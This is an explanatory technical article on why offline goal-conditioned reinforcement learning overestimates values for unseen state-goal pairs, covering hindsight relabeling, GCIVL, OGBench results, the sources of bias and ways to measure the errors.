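# Value Overestimation for Unseen Goals in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning

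## What does a goal-conditioned agent learn from a fixed dataset, and which goals are unseen?

In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, an agent learns to reach whatever goal it is given as input. For example, a user might name a spot in an office building, and a wheeled robot has to drive there from wherever it is. In the offline version, the robot can't practice and must learn entirely from a fixed set of recordings of earlier drives, each a sequence of positions and motor commands.

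The robot usually relies on a value function, a neural network that takes its current state and a goal and outputs a score for how soon it can reach that goal. The robot then favors actions that lead to higher scores. But even a large dataset covers only a small fraction of the possible combinations of state and goal. For the rest, the score depends on how the network generalizes, and it is often too high. The robot then heads for a spot it cannot reach, or takes the wrong corridor to a reachable one.

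*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul et al., 2015) described this kind of function as V(s,g), a single network that generalizes over goals as well as states. In the paper's experiments, the network could generalize to goals absent from training. An agent that practices live tends to correct mistakes in this generalization. For example, a robot that overvalues a blocked route drives it, hits the obstacle and lowers the value. A robot that learns only from recordings can't try the route to correct its estimate.

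### Values as discounted step counts

A state s describes the agent's situation at one moment. For the office robot, it might be a position and a heading; for the simulated four-legged "ant" used in much of this research, it is a list of 29 numbers. An action a is the command for one time step. A policy π(a|s,g) gives the probability of each action in state s when the goal is g. Most work in the field lets any state serve as a goal. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark behind most of the results below, defines the task as reaching any state from any other in the fewest steps.

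The reward that encodes this task is −1 for every step before the goal and 0 at the goal. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, shrinks later rewards, so that a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its face value. The true value V(s,g) is the discounted sum of rewards that the best policy collects on its way from s to g. It satisfies V(g,g) = 0 and, for every other state,

V(s,g) = −1 + γ · maxₐ V(s′,g)

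where s′ is the state to which action a leads. (If chance plays a part, the average over possible next states replaces V(s′,g).) This is the Bellman equation. The Bellman update takes the right-hand side, computed from current estimates, as the new estimate for the left. Because the target for one state contains the network's own estimate for the next state, researchers call this kind of training bootstrapping.

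Working backward from the goal gives the values directly. One step away the value is −1, two steps away it is −1 − γ, and n steps away it is

−(1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹) = −(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ).

If the agent can never reach the goal, the sum never ends and the value is at its minimum, −1/(1 − γ), which is −100 when γ = 0.99. For an arbitrary policy, −V is the expected discounted number of steps until the agent first reaches the goal (Bae, Hwang and colleagues, 2026, *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*). This is why many methods treat −V as a distance.

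Value does not change in proportion to distance, though. At γ = 0.99, a goal 10 steps away has a value of −9.6, a goal 100 steps away −63.4, and a goal 500 steps away −99.3. A goal the agent can never reach has a value of −100, less than one point below the 500-step goal, so a small error in V can make an unreachable goal look like a distant one. OGBench uses γ = 0.995 for its largest mazes and its humanoid, which lowers the value of an unreachable goal to −200 and that of a 500-step goal to about −184.

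### Training goals chosen after the fact

The recordings have no goal labels, so nothing marks a drive from the lobby to the kitchen as an attempt to reach the kitchen. If training used goals picked at random, most recorded steps would only ever earn −1. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) addressed this problem in *Hindsight Experience Replay*. Their example is a shot that misses the net but would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Their method takes a recorded step, picks a state that the same trajectory reached later, and computes the reward as if that state had been the goal.

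Hindsight relabeling treats every trajectory as a successful attempt to reach each state it passed through. A 200-step trajectory yields about 20,000 pairs of an earlier state and a later goal. It cannot yield pairs whose state and goal come from different trajectories, but a robot needs values for those pairs to combine two recorded drives.

Standard training therefore draws its goals from a mixture. In OGBench's settings for value learning, 20 percent of the goals are the current state itself, 50 percent are later states of the same trajectory, with near ones more likely than far ones, and 30 percent are random states from the whole dataset. The current-state goals keep V(g,g) at zero. The later states give pairs whose complete route is in the data. Only the random states can pair a state with a goal from another trajectory.

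In nearly all of those random pairs, the goal does not appear later in the state's trajectory. A typical OGBench maze dataset holds a million transitions, split into either 1,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps or 5,000 trajectories of 200. A randomly drawn goal lies later in the same trajectory as a randomly drawn state about once in 2,000 draws with the long trajectories and once in 10,000 with the short ones. Almost a third of value training therefore uses pairs for which no single trajectory contains a route.

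Park, Frans and colleagues found that policies usually do better when their training goals are only later states of the same trajectory, without random goals added, except on datasets of short fragments or random wandering. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) mixed unrelated dataset states into the policy's training goals, and performance fell for every algorithm they tried. They argue that a recorded action carries little information about an unrelated goal, so the policy learns to rely less on the goal and more on the current state. Many systems therefore use different mixtures of goals for the value function and the policy.

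### The GCIVL loss

The standard method for fitting V(s,g) to such data is goal-conditioned implicit V-learning, or GCIVL, which Park, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *HIQL*, introduced. It minimizes the average, over recorded transitions (s,s′) and goals g from the mixture, of

ℓ( r(s,g) + γV̄(s′,g) − V(s,g) )

where ℓ(x) = κx² if x is zero or positive, and ℓ(x) = (1 − κ)x² if x is negative.

The reward r(s,g) is 0 when s is the goal and −1 otherwise. The target network V̄ is a copy of V whose weights change more slowly, which keeps the target from shifting abruptly with every training step. γV̄(s′,g) is the discounted estimate for the next recorded state, and V(s,g) is the estimate that training adjusts. The difference r(s,g) + γV̄(s′,g) − V(s,g) is positive when the recorded step led to a better outcome than the current estimate implied.

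The function ℓ stands in for the maximum over actions in the Bellman equation. This is expectile regression, a squared loss with different weights for positive and negative errors. OGBench sets κ to 0.9, so an outcome above the estimate pulls nine times as hard as an outcome equally far below it. Suppose the data contain two equally common moves out of a state, one with a target of −10 and the other with a target of −20. An ordinary squared loss would settle at −15. The expectile loss settles at −11, close to the better move, and as κ approaches 1 the estimate approaches the best recorded outcome. (In environments with chance this also rewards luck, since the loss cannot separate a good decision from a fortunate result.)

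The loss contains no actions, so training never requires a value for an action missing from the dataset. It does require values for unfamiliar state-goal pairs, even though s, s′ and g all come from the dataset. When g is a random state, the dataset may contain no path from s′ to g, but the network must still estimate V̄(s′,g).

GCIVL turns its values into a policy by imitating the recorded actions, giving each one a weight that grows exponentially with V(s′,g) − V(s,g). The policy therefore mostly copies actions that, according to V, brought the agent closer to the goal.

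Three related ideas recur throughout the literature:

- Q(s,a,g) is the value of taking action a first and acting as well as possible towards g afterwards. GCIQL is the variant of GCIVL that learns Q alongside V.
- HIQL is a two-level version of GCIVL: one policy picks a subgoal some steps ahead, another picks actions to reach that subgoal, and both come from the same V.
- The triangle inequality is the rule that going from s to g directly never takes longer than going by way of some third state w. In terms of values, V(s,g) ≥ V(s,w) + V(w,g).

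A quasimetric is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality and is zero from any point to itself, but may differ between the two directions. Travel time works this way, since a robot can roll off a ledge in one step but need fifty to return by the ramp, or have no way back at all. The distances −V(s,g) of a perfect value function form a quasimetric, and some methods build that structure into the network.

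### Four kinds of unseen pair

"Unseen goal" covers several situations, and a small maze can illustrate all of them. Five cells, A to E, form a corridor in which a robot can move one cell per step in either direction. An alcove, F, opens off cell D. A ledge, L, is above cell A, and the robot can drop from it into the corridor but cannot climb back up.

```
L           F
↓           |
A - B - C - D - E
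```

The dataset consists of three recordings: A→B→C, C→D→E, and L→A. None of them includes a move west or a visit to the alcove.

*Conservative Offline Goal-Conditioned Implicit V-Learning* (Ke, Lin and colleagues, 2025) classifies state–goal pairs in two ways. A pair is in-trajectory if the goal occurs after the state in a single recording, and cross-trajectory otherwise. A pair is connected if a chain of recorded transitions leads from the state to the goal, even if the transitions come from different recordings, and unconnected otherwise. Order matters in both definitions. The pair (C,A) is cross-trajectory even though both cells occur in the first recording, because that recording visits A before C.

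The table gives the true value of five pairs at γ = 0.99, both in the real maze and in an imaginary maze with only the recorded moves.

| State, goal | Kind of pair | Value in the real maze | Value with recorded moves only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | in-trajectory | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| A, E | connected, cross-trajectory | −3.94 | −3.94 |
| E, A | unconnected, but reachable | −3.94 | −100 |
| C, F | off-support goal, but reachable | −1.99 | −100 |
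| A, L | unreachable | −100 | −100 |

For the pair (A,E), no single recording covers the whole corridor, but two recordings meet at C, so an agent can reach E from A by joining them. Researchers call this stitching, and it is a major reason for learning values.

The pair (E,A) has no recorded route, although the robot could drive back. The alcove F does not appear in the data. Training goals are drawn at random from recorded states, so they include A and L but never F, and any value the network gives F comes entirely from generalization. L is in the data, but no policy can take the robot there from the corridor, so a recorded goal is not necessarily reachable.

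Suppose that a trained network outputs −20 for (E,A). This is about 16 lower than the correct value in the real maze, but 80 higher than the correct value if only the recorded moves are possible. Whether a value counts as an overestimate therefore depends on which of the two it is compared with, and papers in this field do not always specify this.

*Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) takes the dataset's coverage to determine the effective states, actions and goals available for learning. On that view, a robot with no evidence of a way back should not assume there is one. Ke and colleagues likewise want low values for every unconnected pair. But the robot is used in the real maze, where A is four steps from E, so a value of −100 for (E,A) treats a reachable goal as unreachable. The recordings contain no evidence of a route from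 E to A or from A to L, so any method that scores the two pairs differently relies on an assumption from outside the data, for instance that a robot can usually drive back the way it came.

The definition of a connected pair requires recordings that pass through exactly the same state, but each state of the ant consists of 29 continuous numbers, so two recordings will practically never share one. Taken literally, the definition would make nearly every cross-trajectory pair unconnected. In practice, "connected" has to mean connected up to some tolerance, and choosing the tolerance means judging which nearby states can substitute for each other.

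### OGBench

OGBench contains 85 datasets in eight types of simulated environment. In the maze tasks the agent is a point mass, an ant or a humanoid, and the largest maze can take the humanoid 3,000 steps to cross. Another maze has teleporters with random exits, one of which is a dead end. The remaining tasks include a drawing game, an ant that dribbles a ball, and a robot arm that rearranges cubes, opens drawers or presses the buttons of a puzzle.

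Most of the mazes come with two main datasets, "navigate" and "stitch". For "navigate", a noisy expert moved through the maze from one random goal to the next, which gives long recordings that contain long routes. For "stitch", each recording covers at most four maze cells, and the agent may have to join as many as eight recordings to reach a test goal. It therefore has to rely on value estimates for states and goals that come from different recordings.

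The button puzzles contain examples of the rarer categories. Each press flips the color of a button and its neighbors, and the goal is a pattern of colors. The 4×6 puzzle has 16.8 million patterns, all reachable, and a standard dataset of 5 million transitions. At least two thirds of the patterns therefore never occur in the data, and each of those is an off-support goal that the arm could reach. On the 4×4 puzzle, Park, Frans and colleagues point out that some patterns are impossible to reach from a given start. They suggest checking this with algebra, and the rank of the matrix of button effects shows that only one pattern in 16 is reachable.

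Each task has five fixed start-goal pairs for testing, and the score is the average success rate across them. Testing on several goals changes the conclusions. On an older benchmark with a single test goal, GCIQL beat QRL, a method based on quasimetrics, by 64 percent to 37 percent. With five goals in the same maze layout and new data, QRL won by 75 percent to 34 percent.

The standard methods do poorly at stitching. With the ant in the medium maze, GCIVL succeeds in 72 percent of attempts on the navigate data and 44 percent on the stitch data. In the giant maze, HIQL drops from 65 percent to 2, and GCIVL scores zero on both. But in the October 2026 comparison by Bae and colleagues, two methods that plan over a graph of recorded states each reach 88 percent on the giant stitch task. In *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Kang, Kim and Oh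 (2026) plotted GCIVL's values for the large maze with stitch data, where it scores 18 percent, and found that high values extended through the walls around the goal.

An average over five goals can hide large differences between them. GCIVL averages 45 percent for the point mass in the large maze with navigate data, but its success rates on the individual goals are 76, 0, 98, 0 and 53 percent. The choice of test goals also affects the score. Park, Frans and colleagues made sure that every test goal in the puzzles is solvable, so a method that badly overestimates the value of impossible patterns in the 4×4 puzzle is never tested on one. Its score suffers only if those inflated values also lead to worse actions on the way to a reachable pattern.

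## Why are values for unseen state–goal pairs too high?

In offline goal-conditioned training, several mechanisms push a network's errors on unfamiliar state–goal pairs upward. Random errors alone would make about as many values too low as too high. Some of these mechanisms affect only goals with no recorded route from the current state, while others inflate values even for pairs that occur together in a single recording.

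### Relabeled data contain only successes

Hindsight relabeling produces only successful examples. In the corridor maze from the previous section, the recording L→A shows that a robot on the ledge can reach cell A, but no recording shows a robot in A trying and failing to reach the ledge.

Chebotar, Hausman and colleagues (2021) faced this problem in *Actionable Models*, where they trained real robots on camera images from earlier tasks. Their Q function estimates the probability of reaching the goal, and every relabeled trajectory gets a reward of 1. Without discounting, a function that returned 1 for every state, action and goal would fit all these examples perfectly. Chebotar and colleagues point out that the data don't show which actions fail to reach a goal, so the Q-values of those actions may be too high. In their experiments, standard relabeling generally failed to produce an effective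 Q function from offline data unless they added artificial failures for unseen actions.

A reward of −1 per step rules out the constant solution, because longer routes now have lower values. But relabeled goals still provide no example of failure. At γ = 0.99, the most distant relabeled goal in a 200-step trajectory has a value of −86.6, so the network never has to fit a value as low as the −100 that an unreachable goal should have.

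The random goals in GCIVL's training mixture don't fill this gap, even though most of them don't appear later in the state's own trajectory. The reward for a step is −1 whether the goal is ten steps away or unreachable, so all the information about reachability has to come from the rest of the target, γV̄(s′,g), which is the network's own estimate. Chebotar and colleagues similarly use the current Q-value in place of a reward for goals from other trajectories, because they don't know whether the robot can reach those goals.

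The lack of failure examples matters most for unconnected state–goal pairs and for actions that aren't in the data. For a connected pair, bootstrapping can at least propagate the value of a recorded success back along the chain of transitions.

### Some estimates never receive an update

Ke and colleagues use a small example to show how one wrong value can redirect an agent. The dataset contains moves from state s1 to s2, from s1 to s3, and from s2 to the goal, g1. It contains no moves from s3.

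```
s1 → s2 → g1
↓
s3
```

Each step costs 1 and there is no discounting, so V(s2,g1) should be −1 and V(s1,g1) should be −2. Training has no transition with which to update V(s3,g1), so it keeps its initial value, which Ke and colleagues assume to be 0. The Bellman update for s1 then gives

V(s1,g1) = −1 + max(V(s2,g1), V(s3,g1)) = −1 + max(−1, 0) = −1.

At s1, the move to s3 has an estimated value of −1 and the move to s2 has an estimated value of −2, so the policy chooses s3, the dead end. An initial value near 0 is realistic because newly initialized networks usually output small numbers. On this reward scale, 0 is the value of already being at the goal.

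The same error can mislead an agent from much further away. Suppose that γ = 0.99 and a long corridor ends in a state whose value is stuck at 0. A state 50 steps before that dead end gets a value of −39.5, as if the goal were 50 steps away. Its value should be −100, because no recorded route leads from it to the goal. If another corridor leads to the goal in 60 steps, its value is −45.3, so the agent chooses the dead end. This can happen even if the stuck value is below 0. At −60, the dead end has the value of a state 91 steps from the goal, so the state 50 steps before it still has a higher value than any real route of more than 141 steps.

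The lack of a recorded route to the goal, which Ke and colleagues give as the cause of the stuck value, would not be enough by itself. In a table with a separate entry for every state–goal pair, the values of unconnected pairs would sink to −100 without any special penalty, provided every state has at least one recorded move leaving it. If no chain of moves leads from s to g, then none leads to g from any state that follows s, so the entries for all these states depend only on one another. If they start at 0, one complete round of updates lowers them to −1 and a second lowers them to −1.99. They reach −63.4 after 100 rounds and −99.3 after 500.

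The error therefore requires either trajectory ends or a network that generalizes. The last state of a trajectory appears as the next state s′ in one transition but never as the starting state s, so training uses its value in a target but never corrects it directly. A typical OGBench maze dataset has 1,000 or 5,000 such final states.

The ant's recordings almost never share an exact state, so a table would fail completely. Each trajectory would be isolated from the others, and the value of its last state would stay at 0. For any goal in another trajectory, a state's value would depend only on the number of steps left in its own recording: −86.6 at the start of a 200-step trajectory, −63.4 halfway through and −9.6 ten steps before the end. A network avoids this because training on similar states from other trajectories also changes its estimate for the last state. Those changes may correct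 the estimate or inflate it further.

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same mechanism in agents that practice inside a learned simulator for a few steps at a time. Some states appear only at the last step of a practice run, so training uses their values but never updates them. Learning still failed when error-free dynamics replaced the learned simulator, so the simulator's errors cannot fully explain the failure.

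It is harder to establish how much damage unconnected pairs do in practice. Ke and colleagues varied the share of random goals in GCIVL's training on the large point maze. With navigate data, the success rate was highest with no random goals. Inflated values on unconnected pairs would cause this, but success rates don't show which values were wrong.

Their map of the values GCIVL learned from stitch data in the giant point maze complicates the explanation. Far from the goal, the values are nearly uniform at around −200, the minimum for a maze of this size. The values of many pairs evidently fell as entries in a table would, even though the point mass can reach the goal from all of those places. Some pairs can therefore have values stuck too high while others in the same network have values that are too low.

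### Taking a maximum selects upward errors

The Bellman update uses the maximum of several estimates, and an estimate that is too high is more likely to be the maximum. Suppose that two moves are each truly worth −50. Each estimate is off by 10 points and is equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the other. In three cases out of four, at least one estimate is too high and the maximum is −40. In the remaining case, both are too low and the maximum is −60. The average maximum is therefore −45, 5 points above the true value, although neither estimate is biased. With ten such moves, the average is about −40.

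The general rule for any estimates X₁, …, Xₙ is

E[max(X₁, …, Xₙ)] ≥ max(E[X₁], …, E[Xₙ]),

where E is the average over the random errors. It holds because the maximum is never smaller than any single estimate. Researchers call the gap maximization bias.

Bootstrapping then accumulates this error. If noise adds 0.1 at every update, the reward for each step appears to be −0.9 instead of −1. The value of an unreachable goal then settles at −90, the correct value for a goal 229 steps away, instead of −100.

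The bias tends to be larger for distant goals. In *HIQL*, Park and colleagues observed that the noise in learned values generally grows with the distance to the goal. They illustrate this with an agent that moves left or right along a line, where the noise is proportional to the true value. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 percent of the true value and there is no discounting. For an agent 50 steps from the goal, the two neighboring positions are worth −49 and −51. The higher of the two noisy estimates averages −47.1, almost 2 points above the true value of the better position. For an agent 5 steps away, the same calculation gives a bias of less than 0.001.

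This bias does not depend on whether a pair is connected, so it can also inflate the values of pairs within a trajectory. It is largest for distant goals, which often lie in other trajectories.

When actions are continuous, such as the ant's joint commands, an algorithm cannot compare all of them. Many methods instead train a policy network to find the action with the highest Q-value. *Dual Advantage Fields* (Zemtsov, Bobrin et al., 2026) identifies this step as a source of maximization bias. An action that is absent from the data can have a badly wrong Q-value, and the policy network may choose that action if the value is too high. GCIVL avoids this because its value loss contains no actions.

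Its expectile loss still gives more weight to higher targets. If the targets for two equally common moves are −40 and −60 purely because of noise, a weight of 0.9 on the higher one gives −42 instead of the average, −50. By contrast, *Moderate Actor-Critic Methods* (2025) mixes the ordinary training target with a low expectile, which gives more weight to worse outcomes, to counteract overestimation.

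### Values leak through walls

A neural network computes all its values from one set of weights, so an update for one state also changes its estimates for others, especially those with similar coordinates. This is useful in open space, but two positions on opposite sides of a wall can have almost the same coordinates and still be hundreds of steps apart. At γ = 0.99, a position 5 steps from the goal has a value of −4.9. A position just behind the wall, 300 steps from the goal by the shortest route, should have a value of −95.1, so the network has to fit a drop of 90 points across the thickness of the wall.

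Kang and colleagues mapped GCIVL's values for four test goals in the large ant maze. An ordinary fully connected network gave high values to positions close to the goal in a straight line, even when walls stood in between.

One experiment separated the effect of the network from that of the loss by keeping GCIVL's loss and replacing the ordinary network with one whose output is always a quasimetric. The leakage decreased, although the data did not change. Two other algorithms with different losses, GCFQL and GCXVL, also leaked when they used ordinary networks.

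Not every method failed in this way. Kang and colleagues also tested contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL), which learns to distinguish goals that follow a state in its trajectory from unrelated ones. CRL leaked when it compared states and goals with a dot product. When it used a distance instead, the map showed little visible leakage but had irregular ripples throughout the maze. These comparisons were made by eye on maps of a single maze, so they are better evidence that the pattern exists than of its average size.

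Bootstrapping only weakly corrects the high values that leak across the wall. Suppose the network gives −5 to a whole patch of positions behind the wall. A recorded move within the patch has a target of −1 + 0.99 × (−5) = −5.95, less than one point lower. GCIVL's loss, with a weight of 0.9, weights this downward error only a ninth as much as an upward error of the same size. Updates on the goal's side of the wall can also raise the estimate again. The patch's values fall properly only once lower values spread in from its edges or the network learns to separate the two sides.

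The same tendency appears outside offline learning. *ChronoSRL* (2026) tested a learned distance in an ant maze where the goal lies behind a wall. The learned distance tracked the number of steps the ant still needed when training included extra loss terms that shape the distance's geometry, but partly tracked the straight-line distance to the goal without them.

A simple correlation can hide this error. *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) points out that straight-line distance also correlates with route length, so a network can rank most positions correctly without learning where the walls are. The paper therefore also tests pairs that are close in a straight line but far apart by route because a wall blocks the direct path.

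Leakage can affect any state–goal pair, but when the state and goal come from the same trajectory, the recorded route between them pulls the value back towards the correct one. Pairs from different trajectories have less direct support, and off-support goals such as the alcove F have none. The agent needs generalization to join recordings, so switching it off would not solve the problem.

### Expectile regression rewards luck

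In an environment with chance, the expectile loss can greatly overrate a gamble. Suppose that a single action leads to one of two equally likely outcomes, with targets of 0 and −100. The average is −50. With a weight of 0.9 on errors above the estimate m and 0.1 on errors below it, the loss is smallest when

0.9 × (0 − m) + 0.1 × (−100 − m) = 0,

which gives m = −10. The robot cannot choose the good outcome, but its value function rates the gamble almost as highly as a certain success.

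*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021), which introduced the method GCIVL derives from, avoids this by using two separate functions. It fits Q(s,a) with an ordinary squared loss, which averages over what happens after an action, then applies the expectile loss only to the differences between actions. In the example, Q would be −50, and V would also be −50 because there is only one action to choose from.

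GCIVL has no Q function, so it can learn values from recordings without action labels, such as videos. Park and colleagues acknowledge in *HIQL* that the loss is unbiased only in deterministic environments, and that using it elsewhere means "implicitly assuming that all noise is controllable."

OGBench's teleporter maze is designed to expose this bias. Suppose the value for the goal is −20 at two of the three random exits and −100 at the third, which is a dead end. The average value of entering the teleporter is then −46.7, but the expectile loss gives an estimate of −24.2. A robot using these estimates would choose the teleporter, with its one-in-three risk of getting stuck, over a safe 51-step route with a value of about −40.

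However, the benchmark scores don't show a clear advantage for averaging over chance. GCIQL learns a Q function, so it should handle the teleporters better than GCIVL. But with the ant, Park and colleagues measured success rates of 35 percent for GCIQL and 39 percent for GCIVL on the navigate data, and 17 and 39 percent on the stitch data. The two methods also differ in other ways, so these scores can't show how much optimism about luck hurts performance.

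Relabeling can introduce a similar bias even with an ordinary squared loss. *GTRL* (2026) notes that hindsight relabeling is unbiased only when the dynamics are deterministic. If a gate sends the robot to room X or room Y at random, and the robot can't get from one room to the other, relabeling for a goal in X uses only the recordings in which the gate led to X. The failures to reach X are also in the dataset, but they are relabeled as successful trips to Y. Rare successes can therefore make an unreliable route look dependable, which Bae and colleagues call a path mirage.

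The overestimation here starts with pairs that are fully in the data, including in-trajectory pairs. Bootstrapping then spreads it to cross-trajectory pairs whose routes include the same gamble.

### Would more data help?

More data would not correct the optimism about luck. With a million recordings of the gamble above, the expectile estimate would vary less but still be centered on −10.

More recordings would not make relabeling produce failures, because relabeling would turn them into additional successes. A wider range of recorded actions can help. If a dataset contained every action from every state, complete updates to a table of values would lower the values of unreachable goals to −100, even with no examples labeled as failures. Continuous states and actions make this coverage impossible, although denser recordings come closer to it.

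Training can correct a value stuck at the end of an older recording if new recordings pass through that place and continue. If every recording that reaches the place stops there, its value will never receive a direct update, however many recordings there are. Each new recording also adds an end of its own, so a few long recordings may help more than many short ones.

More data reduces maximization bias to the extent that the errors come from limited samples. Four times as many independent samples roughly halve these errors, which would reduce the bias in the two-move example from 5 points to about 2.5. Errors that occur because the network can't fit the true values would remain.

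Extra recordings near walls would give the network more evidence of the drop in value there, but the network would still have to fit that drop. *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL* notes that ordinary networks can learn a maze's branching geometry but may need to be much deeper to do so. Kang and colleagues reduced the leakage by changing only the network.

Some tasks also have too many state–goal pairs to learn each one from examples. The 4×6 button puzzle has 16.8 million color patterns, which form about 280 trillion pairs of a starting pattern and a goal pattern. Even if a dataset contained every pattern, the values of nearly all pairs would have to come from bootstrapping and generalization.

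## What does an agent do when these values are wrong, and how is the error measured?

An agent compares the values of its possible moves, so an error changes its behavior only if it changes which move looks best. If every value for a goal were 20 points too high, the agent would move exactly as before. But at a junction, an error of one or two points on a single branch can send it down the wrong corridor.

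### How far an error can spread

Ke and colleagues proved a limit on the error that a state–goal pair can inherit from the states that follow it. Let ζₖ(s,g) be the size of the gap between the estimate after k rounds of updates and the true value. Let δₖ(s,g) be the Bellman error, the size of the gap between that estimate and its training target. Then

ζₖ(s,g) ≤ δₖ(s,g) + γ · max ζₖ₋₁(s′,g),

where the maximum runs over all states s′ that one action can lead to. The proof first splits the total error into the Bellman error and the error in the target itself. The target contains the maximum of the successors' values, and this maximum can't be further from the correct one than the worst single estimate is from its own true value.

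Applying the bound repeatedly at γ = 0.99 shows that a Bellman error of 0.1 at every pair can add up to a total error of at most 0.1/(1 − γ) = 10 points, which is how far the value of an unreachable goal drifted in the previous section's noise example. An error of 60 points at a state 50 steps ahead can add at most about 36 points to the error at the current state, because 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.6.

These are upper limits, and the actual error can be far smaller. Suppose a state leads either to a neighbor one step from the goal, with a value of −1, or to a dead end with a true value of −100. If the network estimates the dead end's value at −40, that estimate is off by 60 points, and the bound on the state's inherited error is 59.4. The actual inherited error is zero, because the maximum is still the neighbor's −1. If the network estimates 0 instead, the agent moves to the dead end, even though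 the state's inherited error is only 0.99, against a bound of 99.

The bound therefore shows that bootstrapping can carry an error backward, but not that it usually does. It also doesn't depend on the sign of the error, so it applies equally to values that are too low.

### Wrong order far from the goal

On the best route to a goal, the true value rises with every step. In *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) checked whether learned values do the same. They plotted the learned values of HIQL, the two-level version of GCIVL, along near-optimal routes of 250 to 2,000 steps in four long tasks. The learned values closely matched the optimal ones near the goal, but beyond a certain distance they often fell where they should have risen.

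Such reversals affect the policy directly. HIQL's upper policy imitates recorded moves of 25 steps for the ant and 100 for the humanoid, weighting them exponentially, as GCIVL's policy does. With the scaling constant set to 1, an error that turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 1 shrinks a good move's weight by a factor of about 7, so the policy becomes less likely to choose that move.

To find out which level of HIQL was failing, Ahn and colleagues replaced its upper policy with an oracle that always output the next maze cell on the shortest path. HIQL succeeded in less than 20 percent of attempts on many of the eight mazes they tested. With the oracle, success rose to around 90 percent. The ant and the humanoid could evidently walk to a nearby target, so most of the failures came from the choice of subgoal. Ahn and colleagues attribute these failures to the values, since the same training scheme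 works well for the lower policy. Their plots show that the values are out of order, but underestimation can cause this as well as overestimation.

### Hills that trap the agent

*Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration* (Bagatella and Martius, 2023) describes an error that can stop an agent completely. Let T be the set of states the agent can reach in one step from its current state. The current state is a T-local optimum if its value is higher than that of every other state in T, but some state outside T has a higher value. The optimum has depth k if the agent needs at least k + 1 steps to reach a state with a higher value.

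In the corridor maze from the first section, the true values of cells A to D for the goal E are −3.94, −2.97, −1.99 and −1. Suppose the network gives A a value of −1.5 and gets the others right. From A, the robot can move only to B, which has a lower value, so it stays at A. From B, it drives back to A, because A's value of −1.5 is higher than C's −1.99. The first cell with a higher value than A is D, three steps away, so the hill has depth 2.

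A perfect goal-conditioned value function has no T-local optima. If the goal is reachable from a state, at least one possible next state is closer to it and has a higher value. If the goal is unreachable, it is also unreachable from every next state, so the state and its next states all have the same low value. Every T-local optimum is therefore an estimation error, which may come from a value that is too high at the optimum or from values that are too low around it.

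Bagatella and Martius show an example from a large maze, where a point mass that always moved to the highest-valued next state got trapped in a corner. Planning further ahead can help: under idealized conditions, including a perfect model of the environment, an agent that plans more steps ahead than the depth of any local optimum can always find a higher value, while one with a shorter horizon can stay trapped.

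They then tested whether hills correlate with failure. In each of four simulated environments (the maze, a kitchen, a pushing task and a room with buttons to press in order), they trained 30 value functions on 200,000 exploratory transitions. An agent then planned 15 steps ahead with a learned model of the environment. To estimate whether each state it visited was a hill it could not escape, they sampled possible next states from the model and random states from the dataset.

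In three of the four environments, the median successful trajectory contained no estimated hills. In all four, the median failed trajectory contained at least as large a share of them as the median successful one. The difference was largest in the maze and shrank in the pushing task, which needs only short-term planning.

Bagatella and Martius warn that estimates from samples are noisy, so they also counted how often the value failed to rise over the next 15 steps, which needs no sampling. The same pattern appeared more clearly. Neither result proves that hills caused the failures, because a poor planner can also fail to reach higher values. An agent that is stuck for any reason also stays in the same place, so a single wrongly flagged state can make up much of a failed trajectory.

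### Ways to measure the error

The most direct measure is the learned value minus the true value, but the true value is rarely known. It can be replaced with a Monte Carlo estimate, made by running a policy many times from s towards g and averaging the discounted returns. Wang, Jin and Montana (2023), in *Goal-conditioned Offline Reinforcement Learning through State Space Partitioning*, did this in two small grid mazes. They generated 1,000 trajectories with a policy trained to imitate the dataset and compared the returns with their learned values. Their method also learns a second value, for reaching the next slightly better region of the maze instead of the final goal. The errors in this short-range value had a smaller average and spread than the errors in the value for the final goal.

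They measure error against the value of the policy that produced the data, which suits their method because it tries to learn that value. The same reference would be misleading for GCIVL, which tries to learn the value of the best route. If the recorded policy takes 30 steps to reach a goal that is 10 steps away, its value is −26.0 and the best possible value is −9.6. A perfect estimate of the best value would then appear to be 16.4 points too high.

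In a maze with known shortest routes, researchers can calculate the optimal value directly. Bagatella and Martius did this along expert routes to three goals and found large local peaks in the learned values on one of the routes.

*Occupancy Reward Shaping* (Venugopal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures the order of values rather than the size of their errors, by counting the share of steps on an expert path where the value falls. The test added artificial noise to values calculated from the rewards on five expert paths in the giant ant maze, without using a trained network. Even with tiny noise, the share of steps where the value fell was high.

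Discounting makes the order of values more sensitive to noise far from the goal. At γ = 0.99, the values of states 500 and 499 steps from the goal differ by only 0.007 points. Random noise of 0.05 percent, a level that Venugopal and colleagues used, amounts to about 0.05 points there, so the value would fall on nearly half of the steps toward the goal. At 50 steps from the goal, neighboring values differ by 0.6 points, and the same noise almost never reverses their order. This calculation is consistent with the disorder that Ahn and colleagues saw in trained networks far from the goal, but it doesn't measure how much noise such networks contain.

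The table shows how three of these measures respond to four different faults.

| Fault | Learned value minus best possible value | Falls along an expert path | Success rate on reachable goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value is 20 points too high | detects it | no effect | no effect |
| A hill on the best route | detects it | detects it | drops if the agent gets stuck |
| An inflated dead end beside the route | detects it if the sample includes the dead end | no effect | drops if the agent turns into it |
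| An unreachable goal with the value of a reachable one | detects it | no expert path exists | no effect |

Maps of the learned values, such as the one Ke and colleagues drew for the giant point maze, can show where an error is. But each map covers only one goal, and its colors can't show the differences of a fraction of a point that may determine which way the agent moves.

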